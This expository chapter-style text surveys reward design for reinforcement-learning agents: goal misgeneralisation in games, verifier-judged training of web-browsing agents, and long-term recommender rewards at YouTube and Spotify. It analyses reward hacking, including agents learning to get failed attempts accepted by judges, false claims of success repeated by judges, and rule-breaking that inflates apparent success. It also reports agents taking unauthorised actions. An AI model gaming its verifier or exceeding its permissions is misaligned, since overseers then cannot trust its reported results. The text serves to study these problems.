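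It is debatable whether the agent in the yellow-line task made a mistake, because nothing in training showed whether the line's colour or its shape mattered. The key-collecting agent did make a mistake, because only half the keys were useful and fetching the others delayed its reward. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

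These experiments are better evidence than the anecdotes because Langosco and colleagues controlled the training levels and repeated each result with several random seeds. But they deliberately built in the coincidences that misled the agents, so the results do not show how often such coincidences occur by accident.

The reward was already correct, so changing it would not have helped. The researchers varied the training levels instead. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variation reduced it further. The maze agent was harder to correct. It kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear anywhere within quite a large region near the corner.

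## Training agents to browse the web and judging their success

Unlike a game, which records who won, most websites don't record whether visitors got what they wanted. Designers who train an agent to use websites therefore also need a verifier to decide which attempts succeeded. The verifier's decision is the reward, so the agent learns from wrong decisions as readily as from correct ones.

A user might ask a browser agent to find the cheapest direct flight on a given day. At each step the agent reads the current page, as code or as a screenshot, and chooses an action such as clicking, typing, scrolling or going back. Its final action ends the attempt and usually gives the user an answer. The agent sees only the current page, and it may not be able to tell whether a click worked.

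*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) traces work on web-browsing agents back to hand-written rules in 2000. World of Bits (2017) gave agents simplified web tasks to practise on, and later researchers built more realistic copies of shops, forums and office software. According to *WEBSERV* (2025), WebGPT (2021) let a language model use a search engine, which made it much better at answering questions. But WebGPT learned mainly from successful demonstrations, according to *When and What to Teach* (2026). Companies now sell general browser agents, such as OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer use, and researchers increasingly train open models by trial and error.

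### One training run on live websites

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on real websites and described each stage.

The researchers began with 292,000 task descriptions from WebGym, an existing collection. After removing near-duplicates, unstable websites and anything that overlapped with their tests, they had about 2,200 tasks for reinforcement learning.

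An untrained small model fails too often to learn much from trial and error, so it first imitated a larger one. The larger model attempted each task four times, and the language model GPT-4.1 judged the results. The small model then copied 412 short, successful attempts from 70 websites. Imitation helped most on difficult tasks, where reinforcement learning then raised success by 22.3 percentage points, compared with only 2.3 points without imitation. However, a model that copied 1,900 attempts performed worse after reinforcement learning than the one that copied 412.

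In the main stage, the agent made about 54,000 attempts in parallel browsers, each limited to 15 steps. A second stage raised the limit to 30. At each step the agent saw the latest screenshot, its own earlier reasoning, and short messages about the results of its actions, such as a failed scroll. In a version of the experiment without the earlier reasoning, success on one set of tests fell by 23.7 points, presumably because the agent forgot what it had already tried.

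GPT-4.1 judged each attempt from the instruction, the recent screenshots, the list of actions and the final answer. An attempt earned a positive reward only if the judge accepted it and the agent had used the required format. It earned zero if it failed, and a negative reward if it ended because of repeated format errors. A typical run needed 43,200 verdicts, which cost about \$545.

The update used GRPO, the relative of PPO that compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ receives reward $R_i$, its advantage is

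$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Suppose the agent tries a task eight times, and the judge gives two attempts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes everything the agent wrote in the accepted attempts more likely, including any pointless clicks. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero. Yang and colleagues discarded such groups.

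The average share of tasks completed across three sets of live-website tests rose from 39.3% for the original model to 52.0% after imitation and 68.4% after reinforcement learning. The team examined 100 failed attempts and attributed 51% to blocked access and other problems with the environment, and 27% to poor reasoning or losing track of the user's requirements. Preventing many of these failures would have required more than a better policy.

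### Training on copies of websites

Live sites change, block automated visitors and can't be reset after a mistake, so many researchers train agents on WebArena, a set of self-hosted sites that includes a forum, a shop and a map. WebRL, a method from 2024, trains agents on sites like these. It generates new tasks from the agent's earlier attempts and uses a model trained to judge whether the agent has completed them.

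Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, replaced the trained judge with WebArena's existing rules for checking results. Their agent first imitated 9,460 demonstrations and then practised on 647 tasks, earning 1 for success, 0 for failure and nothing for intermediate steps.

Wei and colleagues also trained only on the current policy's attempts, whereas WebRL reused older ones. In their example, an agent must log out of an account and then edit the user's profile. If its training data came from an older policy that never logged out, the agent would not learn that it had to log in again.

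| System and model | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgent-R1, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% | 165 WebArena tasks |
| WebAgent-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 165 WebArena tasks |
| OpAgent, Qwen3-VL-32B | 27.4% | No imitation stage | 38.1% | WebArena, best of five attempts |
| OpenWebRL, Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.3% | 52.0% | 68.4% | Three sets of live-website tasks |
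| OpenWebRL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.0% | 56.7% | 68.7% | Three sets of live-website tasks |

The tests differ, so only comparisons within a row mean much. With the same Llama model on the same 165 tasks, WebRL completed 70 (42.4%) and WebAgent-R1 completed 74, a difference that could easily be chance. WebAgent-R1's simpler reward did about as well as WebRL's trained judge, which is useful to know because the simpler reward takes less compute.

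Copies of websites have problems too. *WEBSERV* points out that WebAgent-R1 let several agents use the same server, so one agent's actions could disturb another's task. Good results on a copy also may not carry over to live sites. *DynaWeb* (2026) reports that WebRL's success rate on 13 live websites averaged about 31%, ranging from 2.7% on Google Search to 57.5% on the Cambridge Dictionary.

*OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on both kinds of site. For live websites, a language model wrote realistic requests, and a judge called WebJudge scored each attempt from 1 to 5 for completing the task, with further scores for accurate actions and an efficient route. If a login wall or network fault stopped the agent, WebJudge gave −1 and the designers discarded the attempt, so the agent did not learn from obstacles it could not overcome.

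The trained agent averaged 3.56 on 87 new live websites, compared with 2.01 for the original model. This is weak evidence of better browsing, because WebJudge produced these scores and also supplied the training reward. An agent that had learned to get high scores from WebJudge without helping users would also have improved on this test.

For the WebArena result in the table, the agent practised on the test requests themselves, though without access to the answers, and a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the gain was about 8 points instead of 10.7. Much of the gain came from the map site, where success rose from 8.2% to 42.3%. Success on the other four sites rose by 3.5 to 9.3 points. Guo and colleagues also report a much higher figure of 71.6% for a different system, which combines four modules, three of them using Google's Gemini-3-Pro, and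 gives them written tips for each website.

### Rules, answer matching and judges

A check of the *final state* looks for evidence on the website that the task is done, such as a confirmation message or a particular page address. It suits tasks that change something, like posting a comment. It usually misses anything harmful the agent did along the way, and somebody has to write a new check for every task.

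*Answer matching* compares the agent's reply with a stored answer. In an example from Lù and colleagues, a user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent correctly names Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule rejects the reply because only the exact words "Acadia National Park" count as a match.

A language-model judge can read any reply and needs no task-specific rules, so it is the usual choice on live websites. However, it sees only the recorded attempt and may accept the agent's own account of its success. In another of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal put the right box in the basket and stopped, but the judge marked the cereal as bought. In a third, the agent claimed to have applied a search filter after several failed tries, and the judge repeated the claim as fact.

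To measure such errors, Lù and colleagues had six experts review 1,302 attempts by four language models at tasks from five benchmarks. A verifier's *precision* is the share of the attempts it accepted that succeeded, and its *recall* is the share of successful attempts that it accepted.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Judge using GPT-4o and the page's structure | 69.8% | 83.1% |
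| Judge using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the page's structure | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

None of the 12 language-model judges reached 70% precision. The rules were right more often than the judges when they accepted an attempt, but they rejected 44% of the real successes. These errors also changed the ranking of the agents on WebArena, where the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%, while the rules gave GPT-4o 25.6% and Qwen2.5-VL 29.5%.

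These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The experts' labels are also open to dispute. When a second expert labelled one agent's WebArena attempts, the two experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 attempts that Lù and colleagues' experts had called successful and considered eight of them failures.

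### A stricter verifier

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier to catch claims that the screenshots don't support. A language model first writes a list of criteria from the user's request alone, so it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion, instead of reading them all at once or only the last few. It scores the attempt once from the agent's record of its actions and again from the screenshots, which take precedence where the two disagree. A separate pass looks for unrequested side effects, such as buying a warranty with a product.

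The verifier gives two scores. The *process* score rates how well the agent worked, and the *outcome* score records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, yes or no. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall can earn full marks for process but still fails on outcome.

To test it, outside annotators labelled 106 attempts by Fara-7B, a small browser agent, with at least two annotators labelling each attempt. The table compares the verifiers' outcome verdicts with the annotators'. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

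| Verifier and its language model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The annotators agreed with each other about as well as the Universal Verifier agreed with them, with a kappa between 0.53 and 0.57. Giving the older judges a newer model helped, but they still did worse than the Universal Verifier.

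On a second set of 140 attempts, the Universal Verifier accepted only 1% of failures. That figure is probably too low, because the verifier's designer had refined it over 32 experiments on those attempts. The 8% figure is a better guide, but even that rate is a problem when most attempts fail. The published scores imply that only about one attempt in six had succeeded, and that about six in ten of the attempts the verifier accepted were real successes, compared with about two in ten for WebVoyager's original judge.

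Rosset and colleagues also rescored attempts at two of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used:

| Agent and benchmark | Success according to the benchmark's judge | Success according to the Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B, WebVoyager | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5, WebVoyager | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Fara-7B, Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5, Online-Mind2Web | 62.0% | 48.6% |

The Universal Verifier rejects many real successes, so the true rates probably lie between the two columns. OpenWebRL's 68.4% comes from the benchmarks' standard judges, so it may also be too high. Its agent was trained on the verdicts of a similar judge, so it could have learned to get failed attempts accepted as well as to browse. Yang and colleagues' review of failed attempts could not reveal this, because the judge would have counted those attempts as successes.

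*VeriCUA* (2026) describes another kind of verifier, which uses tools to gather evidence and abstains if a recording contains none. It makes tens of calls for each attempt, about ten or more times as many as a simple judge, so it is expensive for a training run with 54,000 attempts.

### When half the rewarded attempts are failures

Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts succeed, and the judge rewards 95% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rewards 95 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures. Only 95 of the 185 rewarded attempts, or 51%, are real successes.

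The same judge's rewards are much more reliable with a stronger agent. If half of all attempts succeed, 90% of the attempts it rewards are real successes. For an agent that mostly fails, false acceptances matter more than missed successes. With the weaker agent, halving the judge's false acceptances to 5% would raise the share of real successes among rewarded attempts from 51% to 68%, while accepting every success instead of 95% would raise it only to 53%.

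This arithmetic can overstate the harm to training. If the judge's errors are random, a success still receives an average reward of 0.95 and a failure only 0.10, so training continues to favour success. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the general rule for methods like GRPO, which is that the learning signal is multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates, here $1 - 0.10 - 0.05 = 0.85$.

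*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) supports this with an experiment that deliberately corrupted the verdicts used to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. With correct verdicts, GRPO reached an average score of 48.4. Wrongly rejecting 10% of correct answers reduced the score to 47.8, and wrongly accepting 10% of incorrect ones reduced it to 46.8. The false acceptances did more damage, but training still worked.

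Real judges make systematic errors rather than random ones. A judge that mistakes a full basket for a purchase will probably do so again, and an agent can learn to produce the failures that the judge accepts. The effect of this difference is easy to calculate for the simplest training method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent imitates only its own accepted attempts. *WebGym* (2026) used this method, and success on its test tasks rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. Suppose the agent in the example is trained this way and copies the accepted attempts perfectly. In the random case, the judge accepts any failure 10% of the time. In the systematic case, it always accepts one kind of failure, which makes up 10% of failures at the start, and never accepts the others.

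| Rounds of training | Random errors: real success | Random errors: judge's acceptance rate | Systematic errors: real success | Systematic errors: judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| 1 | 51% | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| 2 | 91% | 87% | 50% | 97% |
| 3 | 99% | 94% | 49% | 98% |

When the judge's errors are random, each round of imitation filters out most of the remaining failures, but when they are systematic, the first round removes every kind of failure except the one the judge can't recognise, which remains in all later rounds. The agent that actually performs worse has the higher reward throughout.

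### Why accepted failures can take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed this problem for training that follows the reward gradient. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct response. Let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are really failures. The vectors $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ are the directions in which changing the network's parameters most increases the probability of correct responses, accepted failures and rejected responses. The share $q$ grows when

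$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$. The more common accepted failures are, the more of the reward comes from them and the more strongly training favours them. The first term depends on what the responses have in common. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted failures over correct ones. For example, ending with a confident summary might make the judge more likely to accept a real success. If it helps even more to get a failure accepted, learning to write such summaries will increase the share of failures among accepted attempts.

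In the simplest case, a policy chooses among three responses, one of each kind, and training can adjust each probability separately. The first term then equals −1 and the second $2q$, so accepted failures become more likely relative to the correct response only if they already make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. In the earlier example their share is 49%, just below that threshold. If the judge accepted 11% of failures instead of 10%, the share would be 51% and would grow. Real networks have no such exact threshold, because training on one response also changes the probabilities of others.

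An agent can succeed more often even as failures make up a growing share of the attempts its judge accepts. This happens when the overall acceptance rate rises fast enough that correct responses and accepted failures both become more common. The real success rate falls only when the growing share of failures outweighs the rise in acceptance.

Yang and colleagues saw this kind of failure on live websites. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with an untrained judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, the training reward was higher but the agent completed far fewer test tasks. The judge's small size was not the problem, because they also trained a judge of the same size to copy GPT-4.1's verdicts, and it worked almost as well as GPT-4.1. With this trained judge, the agent's average success rate was 68.3%. The trained judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new attempts, though this would not reveal errors that both judges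 make.

Yang and colleagues discovered the Qwen3-VL-8B failure because they had a separate test. Moya and colleagues proved that even a detailed training record is not enough to identify accepted failures, meaning failed attempts that the verifier marked as successful. These attempts produce the same reward, and therefore the same update, as real successes. More verdicts from the same verifier do not help, so designers need outside information, such as human checks on a sample of accepted attempts. In Moya and colleagues' experiments, a correction based on such checks made accepted failures rarer and correct responses more common.

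### Penalising harmful steps

Even a perfect outcome verifier doesn't check how the agent reached the outcome. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) discusses agents that make phone calls and resolve support tickets for people. Such an agent should call only during business hours, should not keep calling someone who doesn't answer, and must complete any required identity checks. An outcome reward cannot express these rules, and breaking them often makes the agent look more successful.

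Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks if it calls only during business hours and 70% if it calls at any time. If the only reward is 1 for each success, the better policy is to ignore business hours. A penalty above 0.1 for each attempt that breaks the rule makes keeping to business hours the better policy.

Li and Shi argue for rewarding the agent for the outcome and penalising it for breaking rules along the way. When every attempt at a task fails, an outcome reward gives GRPO nothing to compare, but if only some of the attempts broke a rule, the agent can still learn from the penalties. A progress reward helps only if the agent can make partial progress, presumably because attempts that all get stuck at the same point earn the same reward.

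Penalties alone lead to what Li and Shi call the *inaction trap*. An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so it gets the best possible score, much like the market makers that stopped trading. Even with a reward for success, an agent can still fall into this trap early in training. If it earns 1 for each success, succeeds in 5% of attempts and loses an average of 0.1 per attempt in penalties, its expected reward is −0.05, so it would do better by doing nothing.

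Rewarding individual good steps has a different risk. *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents, adds 0.1 for every successful use of a tool and subtracts 0.1 for every failed one. Four failed attempts at a task might then score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 instead of all scoring zero, so training can favour the one that got furthest. But an agent could also collect the 0.1 repeatedly by using tools it doesn't need. OpAgent's step rewards avoid this because a useful step earns nothing and a useless one loses about 0.001, so the agent can't gain by repeating either.

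WebAgent-R1 provides the best evidence that an outcome reward is enough. It more than doubled the success rate of its imitation-trained Llama model without rewarding or penalising individual steps. OpenWebRL also had no penalty for extra steps, yet its agent's average attempt on one benchmark shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9 during training. The 15-step limit probably helped, since an agent that wasted steps risked reaching the limit before finishing the task.

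Adding step rewards can also worsen results. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that a policy trained on step rewards is guaranteed to be best for the outcome only if every action that maximises their total also maximises the outcome. Potential-based shaping meets that condition, but a hand-written bonus may not.

In *C3*, Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026) confirm that outcome-only training can reinforce bad steps within successful attempts. But adding signals about those steps to the reward did not consistently improve performance, so a penalty may do little good even when it correctly identifies a bad step. Performance did improve when they left the reward alone and reduced the credit for bad steps after the algorithm had calculated the advantages.

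These results, mostly success rates, are good evidence that an agent can learn to finish tasks from outcome rewards, but they provide little evidence about whether it follows rules that the outcome check doesn't cover. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that agents with internet access had taken unauthorised actions. Designers who want to rule out particular conduct need to penalise it or make it impossible, even if this lowers the success rate.

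How well penalties work depends on how reliably violations are detected. A program can reliably check whether a call was made during business hours, but deciding whether an agent did something unnecessary and potentially harmful on a website is much harder. When Lù and colleagues tested a judge based on GPT-4o mini on this question, experts found side effects in only about 7% of the attempts it had flagged for them. Penalising every attempt that such a judge flagged would mostly punish agents for side effects they had not caused, and with the wrong weights it could teach them not to act.

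## Recommending items for long-term satisfaction

Unlike a browsing agent's task, a recommender's work has no end point at which somebody can check the result. People may use a recommender for years, and its designers see only what users click, watch and skip, plus an occasional survey answer. The designers usually want people to be glad they followed a recommendation, but none of these signals measures that directly.

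In reinforcement learning terms, the state is a summary of the user's history, plus details such as the device and time of day. The action is a list of items to show. The reward comes from what the user does next, such as clicking, watching or coming back the following week. Ie, Jain and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) that most recommenders ignore later consequences and choose the items with the best predicted immediate response.

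In large recommenders, *candidate generators* pick a few hundred items from the catalogue, and a *ranking model* then puts them in order. At the time of Ie and colleagues' work, YouTube had roughly a billion users and 100 million videos. Designers can apply reinforcement learning to either stage.

### Learning from another policy's logs

In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained one of YouTube's candidate generators with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that weights each action by the return that followed it. A video received zero reward if the user did not click it; otherwise, the reward depended on what the user did. The return covered the next 4 to 10 hours.

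The team could not build a realistic simulator of YouTube's users. PPO's small updates did not suit the task either, because the catalogue and people's tastes change quickly while feedback arrives slowly. They therefore trained on logs, most of which came from other recommenders.

Logs like these are biased towards the items the old recommenders showed most. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with ten items with rewards from 1 to 10 and an old policy that chose the worst item ten times as often as the best. An ordinary policy gradient then gives each item a probability proportional to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy chose it. The best item gets only 4.5%, while the fifth and sixth get 13.6% each.

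*Off-policy correction* fixes this by reweighting the records. If $\beta$ is the old policy and $\pi_\theta$ the new one, the training algorithm moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\, R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the return after action $a_t$. If the old policy chose a video 1% of the time in some state and the new policy would choose it 4% of the time, each record of that video counts four times. In the ten-item example, the corrected policy learned to choose the best item.

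YouTube had no record of $\beta$, because many recommenders had contributed to the logs and some always made the same choice in the same state. Chen and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by training a second output of their network to predict which video the system had shown.

The weights can become very large. If the old policy chose a video 0.01% of the time and the new one would choose it 5% of the time, each record of that choice counts 500 times, and a single chance click can dominate the update. The team capped the weights at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

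Their formula corrects only for the current action. It ignores that the new policy would also make different choices later and lead users into different states. A full correction would multiply the ratios for all the steps, and five steps with a ratio of 3 already give a weight of 243. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the ratios over several steps, which should reduce the bias but makes extreme weights more likely.

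Weighting cannot provide evidence about videos that the old policy never showed. To collect such evidence, Chen and colleagues gave 5% of users recommendations drawn partly at random from the policy's more likely choices. A model that also trained on these users' responses increased their viewing time by 0.07%.

They then ran an *A/B test* of the correction, randomly assigning users to the old or new version of the system. The share of picks from outside the generator's most frequently chosen videos nearly tripled. Viewing time did not change significantly, but users watched 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of greater enjoyment. It could also mean that people tried more videos before finding one they liked.

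A similar correction had less encouraging results on past data in *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021), where it did not improve a standard measure of ranking quality. It helped with clicks but not purchases on a version of the measure that adjusted for how often each item appeared in the data. Purchases were a small part of the data, so their corrected weights were especially noisy.

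### Choosing a whole list

A recommender that shows ten videos at once has far too many possible actions to learn about each one separately. With only 100 candidates, there are about $6 \times 10^{19}$ ordered lists of ten.

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that a user responds to at most one item in a list, and that an item's return doesn't depend on the other items. Their policy draws $K$ items independently and removes duplicates. An item with probability $\pi$ in each draw therefore appears in the list with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. The slope of this function gives an extra multiplier for the update:

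$$\lambda_K = K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

For $K = 16$, the value they used on YouTube, the multiplier works out as follows:

| Probability of the item in one draw | Chance that it appears in the list | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 13.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 0.08 |

Once an item is almost certain to appear, training stops raising its probability, which leaves some probability for other good items. Without the multiplier, the policy tends to put nearly all its probability on the best item.

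On YouTube, this change increased viewing time by 0.85% and reduced the number of videos watched by 0.16%. Chen and colleagues counted this as an improvement too, although they had earlier taken an increase in videos watched as a sign of enjoyment. Setting $K$ back to 1 reduced viewing time by 0.66%, which supports the first result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns against adding up the gains from the successive tests, because each new version became the baseline for the next test.

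Ie and colleagues took a different approach, called SlateQ, which learns the long-term value of each item. They assume that the user picks one item from the list or none, and that only this choice affects the reward and the user's next state. The value of a list $A$ in state $s$ is then an average over what the user might pick:

$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\,\bar Q(s,i)$$

$P(i \mid s,A)$ is the chance that the user picks item $i$ from the list $A$, and $\bar Q(s,i)$ is the long-term value if they do. Existing recommenders predict clicks, so designers can often reuse those predictions for $P$.

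For example, suppose a list contains a catchy video that 30% of users would pick and a slower one that 10% would pick. The catchy video is worth 10 minutes of present and future viewing, and the slower one is worth 40 minutes. The other users leave, which counts as zero, so the list is worth $0.3 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 40 = 7$ minutes per user. If the designers replace the catchy video with another slow one worth 40 minutes, some of the people who wanted the catchy video will leave and others will pick a slow one. In a common model of choice, each slow video then attracts 12.5% of users. Only 25% of users click, down from 40%, but the list is now worth $0.25 \times 40 = 10$ minutes per user.

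Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ on YouTube's home page for three weeks. They kept the existing ranking model's inputs and network structure but replaced its prediction of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement. The new version consistently and significantly increased the time users spent in a session, though the size of the gain appears only in a graph.

This is fairly direct evidence that looking further ahead can help, because the rest of the ranking model stayed much the same. However, in this test SlateQ looked ahead only to further engagement. Ie and colleagues think engagement reflects some form of satisfaction, but people can spend a long time watching things they later regret watching.

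### Why clicks can favour the wrong item

Suppose a recommender has to choose between two items. Of every 100 people shown item A, 10 click and a fifth of those are satisfied. Of every 100 shown item B, 6 click and four-fifths of those are satisfied.

| Reward | Item A | Item B | Preferred item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per click | 10 | 6 | A |
| 1 per satisfied click | 2 | 4.8 | B |
| 1 per click, plus 1 if satisfied | 12 | 10.8 | A |
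| 1 per click, plus 2 if satisfied | 14 | 15.6 | B |

An agent rewarded for clicks will learn to show A. With a bonus for satisfaction added, B earns more reward than A only if the bonus is worth more than about 1.43 clicks.

Designers could ask people whether they were satisfied, but they can't interrupt them after every video.

### Predicting answers to surveys that nobody filled in

In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google (2021) used surveys to measure satisfaction on a large commercial platform. The surveys asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, an item they had recently watched or read. Only about 2% of people responded, so roughly one engagement record in several thousand had a rating.

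They first checked whether the surveys added anything to the behavioural data. In more than two million rated interactions, people who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item. But people who finished the same share often gave very different ratings, so completion was a poor substitute for survey ratings.

To use the ratings in training, the team added a second output to Chen and colleagues' type of policy network. The method works as follows:

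1. The network summarises the user's history and context, as it would for any recommendation.
2. For the few interactions with a rating, the second output learns to predict from this summary and the item whether the user was satisfied, meaning a rating of 4 or 5. This training does not alter the summary itself.
3. Most ratings are high, so a lazy model could predict that everybody is satisfied. The team gave the low ratings several times more weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the true proportions.
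4. The second output then predicts satisfaction for all the interactions without a rating.
5. The policy starts training on engagement alone. Once the predictions are good enough, the training algorithm multiplies the engagement reward by the predicted probability of satisfaction.

Despite the paper's title, this is not potential-based shaping. It deliberately changes which policy is best.

Multiplying time spent by predicted satisfaction did not work well enough. Suppose one user spends 20 minutes on an item with a 70% predicted chance of satisfaction, and another spends 10 minutes on an item with a 90% chance. The rewards are 14 and 9, so the item less likely to satisfy still gets the higher reward. In the live test, this version reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. Christakopoulou and colleagues got better results by setting the reward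 to zero whenever the prediction was below 75%, which changes the rewards in the example to 0 and 9. The cut-off is crude, since an item at 74% gets the same zero reward as one that almost everybody dislikes.

They compared the new reward with an engagement-only reward for more than a month:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey responses | +0.48% |
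| One- and two-star survey responses | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals of recommended items | −3.03% |

The top two outcomes are weaker evidence than they seem, because they also depend on predicted survey answers. The predictions came from a separate model with different inputs and a different structure, so a policy is less likely to score well merely by exploiting errors in its own reward. But if people who answer surveys differ from those who don't, both models may have the same bias. Christakopoulou and colleagues also found that predicting "satisfied or not" worked better than predicting the exact rating. They suspected this was because it more closely matched how the measuring model had been trained. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting the measure.

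Likes increased, while dislikes and dismissals decreased. These changes are more convincing because the team used none of the three signals to train the satisfaction predictions.

### Counting what happens if the user leaves

A ranking model may predict clicks, viewing time, likes and more for each video, and the system must combine these predictions into one score. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) report in *Learned Ranking Function* that most deployed systems, including those of Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, used a hand-designed formula, such as a weighted sum, with weights found by search. YouTube did the same until the Learned Ranking Function replaced its formula with a small network trained to estimate long-term satisfaction.

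In SlateQ's example, leaving the list was worth nothing. But a user who leaves the list beside a video may find something good on the home page. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate the *lift* of a video in the list, which is the future reward if the user clicks on it minus the future reward if the user leaves the list.

They also assume that people read down the list and at each video click, leave or carry on. They prove that the best order under this model is to sort videos by

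$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times \left(R_{\text{click}} - R_{\text{leave}}\right)$$

The fraction is the share of people stopping at that video who click it. Suppose it is 0.5 for one video and 0.3 for another, and the future rewards after a click are 10 and 15. If leaving is worth nothing, the scores are 5 and 4.5, so the first video goes on top. If people who leave would still bring a reward of 8 elsewhere on the site, the scores are 1 and 2.1, and the order reverses.

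Wu and colleagues tested this by setting the value of leaving to zero in the live system. The satisfaction measure rose by 0.2% on the watch page, where the list appears beside a video, but fell by 0.46% across all of YouTube. A team that looked only at the watch page would have launched the worse version. This is the scope error described earlier, in which the reward measures the right thing over too small an area.

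The first version of the Learned Ranking Function improved YouTube's main measure by 0.21% over the old formula (95% interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Adding the model of how people read down the list improved it by another 0.66%.

Wu and colleagues also changed how they weighted secondary goals. With fixed weights, a routine change to the network had shifted one secondary measure by 13.15%. They switched to a method that recalculates the weights during training to keep each secondary goal above a set level, similar in spirit to constrained reinforcement learning. The same network change then shifted that measure by only 1.46%.

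### Waiting two months for the reward

Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. A reward that arrives so late causes several problems, which Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) discuss in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*.

One problem is noise. A person sees many recommendations in 60 days, and each has a tiny effect on total listening or on whether the person keeps subscribing. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring that effect to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a lifetime's health. It's also hard to decide which recommendation to credit, because somebody may discover a show through search and return to it only after several reminders on the home page.

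Their solution was to follow only the recommended show. They predict how many days in the next two months a user will return to the show after first trying it, and call this its *stickiness*. For shows that are new to the user, the score is

$$\text{score} = \text{chance of listening now} \times (1 + \text{predicted return days})$$

A show with a 10% chance of a first listen and 2 return days scores 0.3, while one with a 6% chance and 9 return days scores 0.6. The new system would therefore recommend the second show. The old system would have recommended the first, because it chose the show that the user was most likely to try.

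Predicting a show's stickiness requires data from people who discovered it at least 60 days ago. To get enough of them, Maystre and colleagues pooled discoveries from all over the app. This assumes that people who find a show through a banner behave afterwards like people who search for it. The predictions closely matched the results of the live test. In the team's offline experiments, following only one show at a time reduced the data required by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic method.

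The calculation is different for shows the user already knows. If somebody would play the daily news 78% of the time without a recommendation and 80% with one, recommending it adds only 2 percentage points. Recommending a half-forgotten show might raise the chance of a play from 5% to 15%. The full formula therefore subtracts what would have happened without the recommendation. Spotify tested this part only on past data, so its benefit in live use is unproven.

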